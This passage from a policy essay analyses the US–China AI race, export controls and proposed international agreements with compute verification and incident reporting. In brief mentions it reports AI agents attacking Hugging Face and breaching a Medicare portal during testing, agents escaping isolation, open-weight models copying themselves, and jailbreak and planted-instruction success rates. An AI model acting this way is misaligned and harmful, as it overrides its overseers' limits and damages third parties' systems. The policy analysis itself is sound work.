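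*Against racing to AGI* starts with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. It then lowers the value of a race between two states because of the risks, and the value of winning alone because its authors doubt that the winner would dominate the world. With these changes, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, but racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. This is close to the case in which the outcome depends on trust.

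*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because the formula leaves out the risk of catastrophe, a country that slows down to be careful always ends up less secure. Some officials may think this way, but that risk is the reason to slow down.

Counting the danger can change which strategy does better in an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always act unsafely would earn 68 each if there were no danger, compared with 59 each for two safe players. Once the accumulated chance of losing everything exceeds about 13%, the safe pair does better, although the unsafe choice still earns more in any single round.

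Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out a more detailed version with two states that may be unequal. In their model a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that pauses can still win later by building superintelligence safely. They measure the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. For two equal states, with a winner that takes everything and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

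- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race.
- Above about 8.9 times, both pause.

If states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to succeed.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. This is a reason to look carefully at their reading of public opinion, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

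### What the game leaves out

The simple game treats p and q as known, but nobody knows them, and the two governments may disagree. If one believes the risks are 5% and 10%, it will race. Even if the other believes they are 12% and 18%, it will race too, because it sees that its rival is not holding back. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore may not prevent a race.

The game is also too simple because it lets each country only race or hold back. A country can keep developing AI while spending more on safety, or hold back only from the most dangerous kinds. It can also change its mind as it learns more. The loser of a race can still build its own superintelligence, which might be misaligned. The game also counts the losses from mutual restraint as zero, though they would include any medicines and economic growth that advanced AI would have brought.

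Governments do not fully control the decision. Companies race one another within each country, and politicians have to think about the next election. So leaders may accept a risk to the whole world that would look foolish even if they considered only their own country's long-term interest.

The game leaves out people in other countries. A catastrophe would harm Australia, for example, as much as it harmed the racers, but Australia would have no chance of winning and no say in whether to race. Racing can therefore make sense for both great powers even when its risks to the world far outweigh its benefits.

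### Whether China is racing

If China's government has already decided to race, American restraint achieves less. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it has. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest a national effort to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies have a commercial reason to promote it, because fear of China helps them argue against regulation.

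Investment figures also suggest that the race is unequal. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 12 times as high in the United States as in China. That comparison leaves out government spending, which matters more in China. But much of the Chinese government's effort seems to go into using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to be in use across most of the economy by 2027.

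However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A secret government programme would also leave little public evidence, so Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. Chinese companies are clearly competing hard, but it is much less clear that their government has made superintelligence a national goal.

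China's intentions affect whether the United States could persuade it to hold back, but according to the argument about misaligned AI, each country would depend on the other's precautions even if neither wanted a race.

### How China treats safety

Chinese officials and researchers often write about loss of control. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, includes guidelines for developers meant to keep AI under human control, but it has no penalties of its own. China's binding rules on AI have mainly covered content. For example, they require labels on AI-generated material and prohibit chatbot output that undermines the state. The government can evidently make developers obey, but so far it has used this power more to control models' output than to limit what agents might do.

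China also has a counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, called the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. It began as a network of existing universities and laboratories that could represent China in international discussions, rather than as a government agency with its own staff to test models. Foreign researchers therefore have someone to talk to, but they can't tell from the association's existence how carefully anyone checks a new Chinese model before release.

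The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event, comes close to stating premise 3. Its 2025 report argues that a single country's rules can hardly constrain AI, "yet no nation can remain unaffected". It adds that a gap in one country's regulation could grow into a global risk, and calls this the "barrel effect", after a common Chinese image of a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Hirshleifer's islanders had the same problem, because their lowest dyke determined how well the whole island was protected from flooding.

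Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the report with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and contributors came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report shows that the argument has supporters close to Chinese industry and government. But the report is not government policy, and parts of it serve Chinese interests, such as its criticism of American export controls.

Chinese companies' practices are less reassuring than these documents' recommendations. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted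 to divert them from their task.

These results are mainly about misuse, not misalignment. The tests are also more than a year old, and the tester is part of a rival country's government. Still, a company that has done so little about misuse, which is a well-known problem, may not have done much about misalignment, which is harder to address.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. It then published the weights in November and can no longer recall them. Moonshot accepted a lower score for the sake of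 safety, which a developer that cared only about winning would not do, but the model it released is still much better at hacking than the previous one.

### Where a catastrophe is likelier to start

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that an AI catastrophe is more likely to start in China. They pointed to China's eagerness to catch up and its government's record of taking risks with technology and mishandling the disasters that followed. Officials who hide bad news make it harder for anyone to learn from small accidents. An authoritarian government can hide an accident for years, as the Soviet Union did with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

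However, the best-documented incidents so far involve American AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI investigated the incidents and published its findings, but a Chinese company in the same position might have kept quiet or never noticed. The lack of similar reports from China is therefore only weak evidence that nothing similar has happened there, and the OpenAI incidents don't prove that American developers are more careless.

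The risk from each country also depends on how many dangerous systems it builds. Suppose a Chinese project were three times as likely to go catastrophically wrong as an American one, but American companies ran five times as many projects at that level. The first catastrophe would then have about a 63% chance of starting in the United States. Even if Drexel and Kelley are right about the difference in safety culture, the greater danger could still come from America for as long as it leads.

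Neither side's promises settle the question. Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, nine months before the tests of DeepSeek. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team for aligning superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise, as *Against racing to AGI* recounts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 gave failing grades to both Chinese companies it assessed, DeepSeek and Zhipu, but gave no American company more than a C+.

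Each side can also see the other's concern for safety as a tactic. American sceptics may think China talks about global rules to slow the United States down, while Chinese sceptics may think the United States invokes safety to keep China behind, and can cite US restrictions on chips as evidence.

### What export controls do to the risk

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Aschenbrenner called the controls on chips "incredibly prescient". The controls could reduce the risk of an accident by limiting how many developers can build the most dangerous systems. The leading developers might also feel less pressure to cut corners if no competitor was close behind.

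Export controls on chips may not make the winner of the race safer. In the formula s = Δ/e, the winner's safety (s) equals its lead (Δ) divided by the enmity between the competitors (e). If controls increase both the American lead and enmity by a quarter, the winner is no safer than before. Controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Neither is easy to measure, but officials who count only the chips they have kept out of China are ignoring the effect on enmity.

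The country that falls behind may also become more reckless, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests. Roussel and colleagues' model shows when this would happen. Suppose controls put one of two equal states ahead by slightly more than the advantage a state gets by dropping its precautions.

| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to a safe win | Two equal states | One state with a lead |
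|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 times | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Both pause |

If governments think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, a lead helps because the leader can pause whatever its rival does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. If they think it would be only twice as bad, the laggard races in the hope of overtaking a careful leader. It succeeds about 38% of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 6%. That is better than the 15% from a race between equals, but worse than the mutual pause that two equal states might have reached. Export controls are therefore much safer if the Chinese government takes the danger of losing control seriously, but they may make it harder to persuade the government to do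 so.

They also reduce contact. The World Internet Conference complains that a "zero-sum game mindset" leaves less room to cooperate and makes countries less willing to do so. China has an obvious interest in saying this, but the effect is plausible. A Chinese official who believes that American safety proposals are a way to hold China back will be slow to report an accident to Washington.

The controls may not give the United States much of a lead. The World Internet Conference argues that they have not stopped AI from spreading. Aschenbrenner himself estimated in 2024 that Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, a difference he did not expect to stop a determined government. Controls also encourage China to build up its own chip industry, which the United States would later be unable to influence. Rendall and colleagues note that the American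 government has also repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The United States could keep restricting China's access to chips while sharing what it learns about safety. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so Rendall and colleagues think each country has a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, even without an agreement. Some safety findings would be easy to share, such as a description of how a group of agents got round their isolation. Others would also help a rival catch up. For example, training on people's ratings, which Christiano helped develop, began as alignment research but also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

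## What an international agreement would have to do

Even if the United States and China shared their safety research, neither could be sure that the other's developers used it. An international agreement would have to give each country good reason to believe that developers elsewhere take precautions, and a way to respond if they don't.

### Four requirements

The premises of the argument imply that an agreement would have to:

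- cover every developer able to build a dangerous system, including military laboratories, because one failure can be enough
- apply before anyone publishes weights that nobody can recall, and also during training and internal testing, which is when the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face happened
- make developers report incidents within hours or days, so that other countries can protect themselves before copies spread
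- allow verification, which means that each party can check whether the others keep the agreement

Such an agreement could let developers continue as long as they showed inspectors that their precautions worked. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead halt AI development. Allowing development under inspection would sacrifice less than a halt, but compliance would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge how careful a project was, not just whether it existed.

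### Whether a deal between two countries would be enough

The United States and China have most of the leading developers and over two-thirds of the computing power, so a deal between them would cover most of the present danger. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Chan argues that common rules would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals choose whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. Zheng Lefeng replies in the same collection that cooperation between the two countries is necessary but "far from sufficient", because AI spreads too widely. Both were writing about misuse, but Zheng's point also applies to misalignment, since a well-meaning developer in another country could build a dangerous system by accident.

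More countries will be able to build such systems as costs fall. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, a model that costs C today will cost

C × 10^(−t/2)

after t years. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in two years and $1 million in six. Only a few companies can spend $1 billion on one model, but thousands could spend $1 million.

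Suppose a deal between the United States and China cuts the yearly risk posed by each of five American and Chinese developers to 0.5%, for a combined risk of about 2.5%. If ten developers elsewhere then catch up and each pose a yearly risk of 2%, the combined risk rises to about 20%, assuming that failures are independent. A deal between two countries could therefore give the world some extra years, but other countries would have to join before their developers caught up.

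There would be less time if either country let its companies publish the weights of very capable models, because developers elsewhere could modify those models instead of training their own. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so this could be one of the hardest points to negotiate.

The two countries could use the supply of chips to get other countries to join. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If these suppliers took part, the group could refuse to sell chips to countries that ignored its rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already has a similar influence in finance. It has only about 40 members, but most other countries follow its rules because banks are wary of countries on its blacklist.

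Poorer countries may see such a group as a cartel. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection, warns that broad restrictions could widen the technological gap between countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of earlier proposals, describes trade and a share of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives for joining.

### What the main proposals would require

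| Proposal | What each side must do | How others check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional safety treaty | Audit large models and pause any that are too dangerous | Audits, chip records and inspections | Each government enforces the rules at home, with no fixed penalty |
| Red lines | Prevent certain kinds of behaviour, such as unauthorised copying | Registration of large models and international audits | Loss of access to foreign markets |
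| Joint safety research | Contribute researchers, computing power and access to models | There is little to check | The others stop cooperating |
| Certification agency | Meet common standards and restrict trade with countries that don't | The agency examines each country's rules | Loss of the certificate and of trade |
| International monopoly | Leave the most advanced AI to one joint laboratory | Someone must detect secret projects anywhere | No agreed answer |

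#### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering models whose training uses more than a set amount of computing. National AI safety institutes would test these models during development, with access to their inner workings, for risks of both misuse and loss of control. Private auditors would examine each developer's security and its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry for whether an organisation really puts safety first. Development could continue unless an institute found the risk unacceptable, in which case the government would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would cover military projects too.

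The treaty comes close to meeting the four requirements. Its listed provisions don't include incident reporting, but Scholefield and colleagues want countries to introduce it without waiting for a treaty. They think people may support strict rules only after seeing evidence of harm.

The audits are the weak point. Britain's AISI has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Worrying results can also be disputed. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model with a high score on a test of dangerous abilities is not necessarily dangerous, although one with a low score is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that answers difficult questions about biology might still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A government that wanted its company to continue could use this argument against almost any warning.

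Some proposals would require developers to prove that their models are safe. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. If five AI developers each had a risk of catastrophe at that level, the world's total risk would be about 0.05% a year. But nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI model's risk is this low, so requiring such proof would in effect halt the development of these models.

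Each country would also have to trust the other's institute. Neither government is likely to let the other examine its companies' weights, so each institute would test its own country's models. American officials would have little reason to rely on China's counterpart to AISI, which began without its own testing staff.

#### Red lines

Red lines would forbid particular kinds of behaviour. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They wanted to prevent AI systems from:

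- copying or improving themselves without people's explicit approval and help
- unduly increasing their own power and influence
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines

The first line rules out systems that can copy themselves, even if they never do so. Open-weight models have since copied themselves in Palisade's tests, so developers have arguably crossed this line already. A ban on unauthorised copying would be easier to obey, but inspectors would learn of a breach only after a system had started to spread. A workable agreement might need both kinds of rule, with tighter security for any model that can copy itself and an immediate shutdown if one does so without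 permission.

### How to check a limit on computing power

Many proposals use computing power to decide which models need inspection, because more computing usually makes a model more capable. Computing also requires chips that inspectors can count:

number of chips = total operations / (operations per second per chip × seconds)

An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach various limits in 100 days, and roughly how much electricity the chips would use, including cooling.

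| Limit (operations) | Where the limit appears | H100 chips | Electricity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | A draft treaty | 29 | 0.04 |
| 10²⁴ | A proposal for certifying countries | 290 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's order on AI, since revoked | 29,000 | 40 |

A project in the last row would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, so satellites or electricity records could reveal it. But the chips for 10²⁴ operations would fit in one large room. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review sets the limit at 10²¹ operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in a month.

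Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. To enforce the ban, they would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so a developer could not easily break the ban with unmonitored chips.

Verification could begin with the few factories that make advanced chips. Manufacturers and sellers would report where each chip went, and customs and financial records would help reveal missing deliveries. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would identify their customers and report how much each one used. Satellites could look for undeclared data centres, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites.

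Chips could also carry a built-in identifier, or software that detects when someone connects too many of them. Scholefield and colleagues consider such hardware the least feasible form of verification for now, and customs and financial records the most feasible. The hardware needs more research, and countries might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

The checks would not have to catch a secret project immediately. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each month, a project that took a year would have a 28% chance of escaping detection, but one that took three years would have only a 2% chance. Keeping chips away from a secret project therefore slows it down and gives inspectors longer to find it.

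### Where the checks fail

The greatest difficulty is that inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are doing. A developer could divide one large training run among several data centres and describe each part as ordinary business. Inspectors could ask for records of the work, but the records might be false or reveal trade secrets.

A limit on training also misses much of what models do afterwards. The July agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and copies of a stolen model could run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. An agreement would need rules for running very capable models as well as for training them.

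Limits on computing also go out of date as training comes to require less of it. A limit set safely below the dangerous level this year may be above it in a few years. Proposed intervals for reviewing the limit range from a couple of months to a year. Countries that took years to negotiate a treaty would struggle to renegotiate it that often, so they would probably have to let a technical body make the changes.

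Military sites would also be hard to inspect. A government might accept inspectors at a commercial data centre but not at a base where they could learn about its weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice if they suspect cheating, but none did so in its first 25 years. Countries may be reluctant to accuse each other openly, or may fear being accused in return.

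### Cheating and the fear of falling behind

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI also slowed down, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. An agreement would allow companies to be cautious with less fear of falling behind their competitors. But Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told the network that the United States' and China's belief in AI's competitive value "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

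If the United States and China accepted the same limit, Chinese developers could catch up with American ones as they approached the limit. The United States could therefore lose its lead, while China would give up the chance to overtake. Whether either country thinks the agreement is worthwhile depends mainly on how seriously it takes the danger.

Verification matters most when both governments would hold back if they trusted each other. In the two-state game with risks of 12% and 18%, each state needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Inspections that raised each state's confidence from 50% to 75% could therefore prevent a race.

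When the risks are 5% and 10%, a state gains 5 by racing alone, so the agreement also needs a penalty. If inspectors caught cheats half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 10, which is as much as a state would lose in that game if its rival won the race. Other countries could threaten trade sanctions, but they would struggle to impose such a large penalty on the United States or China.

Because a rival might cheat, a country that signs an agreement has good reason to keep its own defences and safety research. The risk of cheating is a weaker reason to refuse any agreement, since without one a rival can still build a dangerous system in secret, and nobody has a right to inspect it.

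### Which safety research rivals can share

Joint research would require less trust than inspections of military sites. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project, modelled on international laboratories such as CERN, that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They see two main obstacles. Companies might refuse to provide their models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their work.

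Another objection is that working together on safety could transfer dangerous knowledge. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects. The risks differ a good deal between kinds of research:

| Research | Why share it | What a rival might gain |
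|---|---|---|
| Ways to detect secret training | A limit on computing depends on them | Ideas for evading detection |
| Descriptions of incidents | Others can look for the same behaviour | Details of security flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Tests for escape or deception | Both sides can compare results | The means to train models to pass the tests |
| Tests of dangerous biological knowledge | Both sides can recognise models that need restrictions | Instructions that could help someone make a weapon |
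| Training methods that make models follow people's intentions | They could prevent misalignment directly | More useful models for companies and armies |

Rivals could reduce some of these risks while still cooperating. They could delay sharing the technical details of an incident until the affected companies have fixed the flaw. They could also agree on a method for biological tests and exchange the results while keeping the questions secret.

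Better training methods would be the hardest to get countries to share, because the methods that help most against misalignment may also bring the largest commercial and military gains. But a country would have more reason to share a method that could prevent a catastrophe than one that only made ordinary mistakes rarer.

### How much power to give a regulator

Some researchers want a single international laboratory to build the most advanced AI and everyone else to stop building it. Under one proposal, this laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would have sole responsibility for models above 10²⁴ operations. Like the 1946 Baruch plan for nuclear technology, it would replace competition with common ownership.

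A monopoly could reduce the risk by ending the race. In the earlier example of five developers, replacing them with one equally careful developer would cut the world's yearly risk from 9.6% to 2%. A monopoly would also have more time for safety work, because no rival could overtake it.

But a misaligned system inside the joint laboratory would start with the world's best computers, and other organisations would have no comparable AI to resist it. People could also abuse the laboratory's power. A government that gained control of the laboratory could dominate every other country, which is why many people oppose a Chinese or American monopoly.

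A certification agency would have much less power. Under a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, it would check whether countries enforced common standards but would not build advanced AI itself. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would not create a privileged laboratory either, because it would allow no exemption for an international research institute.

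Countries could further limit a regulator's power by, for example, keeping inspectors separate from developers, publishing the reasons for decisions and making the regulator's powers expire unless members renewed them. Requiring American and Chinese consent for every important decision would prevent either country from using the regulator against the other, but it would also let each protect a dangerous project of its own. The Soviet veto in the Security Council caused the same problem for the Biological Weapons Convention.

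One compromise would let either country demand a short pause but require both to agree before extending it. A rival could still abuse this to delay a project, but not to stop it permanently. The pause would give inspectors time to investigate, though it might be too short if the evidence was unclear.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have not yet agreed to anything like these proposals. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but it created no binding duties or inspections and accepted that countries might take different approaches. Several Western and Asian governments, but not China, also agreed at Bletchley on a plan to test models before release.

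The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results, according to Zheng. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment showed that the two countries could agree on a limit, but it does not make companies' experimental models safer.

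#### The incident channel of September 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written accounts of the agreement. The accounts match closely, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

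Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more openness between the two leading AI powers, and American officials had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the agreement includes no means of enforcement or verification. She compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misunderstand each other.

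*Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua, is only a few sentences long. It does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting or name the officials who will run the channel. Whether the channel would help depends on these details. The Medicare breach, for instance, might not have counted as a national security incident, and a government can't report what its companies have not disclosed to it.

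A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel might be more reliable if technical staff were in regular contact and could exchange information about minor incidents before a serious one occurred.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

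#### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two agreed on minimum safeguards, but that the United States had tightened chip export restrictions shortly before the meeting.

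Bessent made the clearest claim of an agreement, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Udinmwen adds that neither side has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Unless the governments publish a text, other countries can't know exactly what they promised.

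| Step | Status | Rules for training and testing | Incident reports | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Written, not binding | General responsibility for developers | No duty | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Written, not binding | None | None | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Written, not binding | None | A channel, but no published duty to use it | None |
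| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Reported remarks | None | Nothing new | None |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Human oversight and control of risks | Quick reports from developers | Independent experts, with no published inspection powers |

#### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposed compact comes closest to meeting the four requirements, but no other government has committed to it yet. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help those that cannot test advanced models themselves.

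The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it covers most of the leading developers. But its decisions are not legally binding, and any member can block them. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort to prevent loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. Trump's opposition to global rules makes an agreement on binding limits unlikely for now. Taiwan is not a G20 member, although any limit on chips would depend on its factories.

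Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Britain could legislate before the G20 acts. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could require careful testing and quick incident reports from one of the world's leading developers. Britain could then show other governments how the rules worked in practice.

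Quick incident reporting may be the easiest part of the compact to agree on. It would not require the United States or China to slow down or admit foreign inspectors, and both have already accepted a channel that could carry such reports. The two governments would still have to require their companies to tell them when something had gone wrong.
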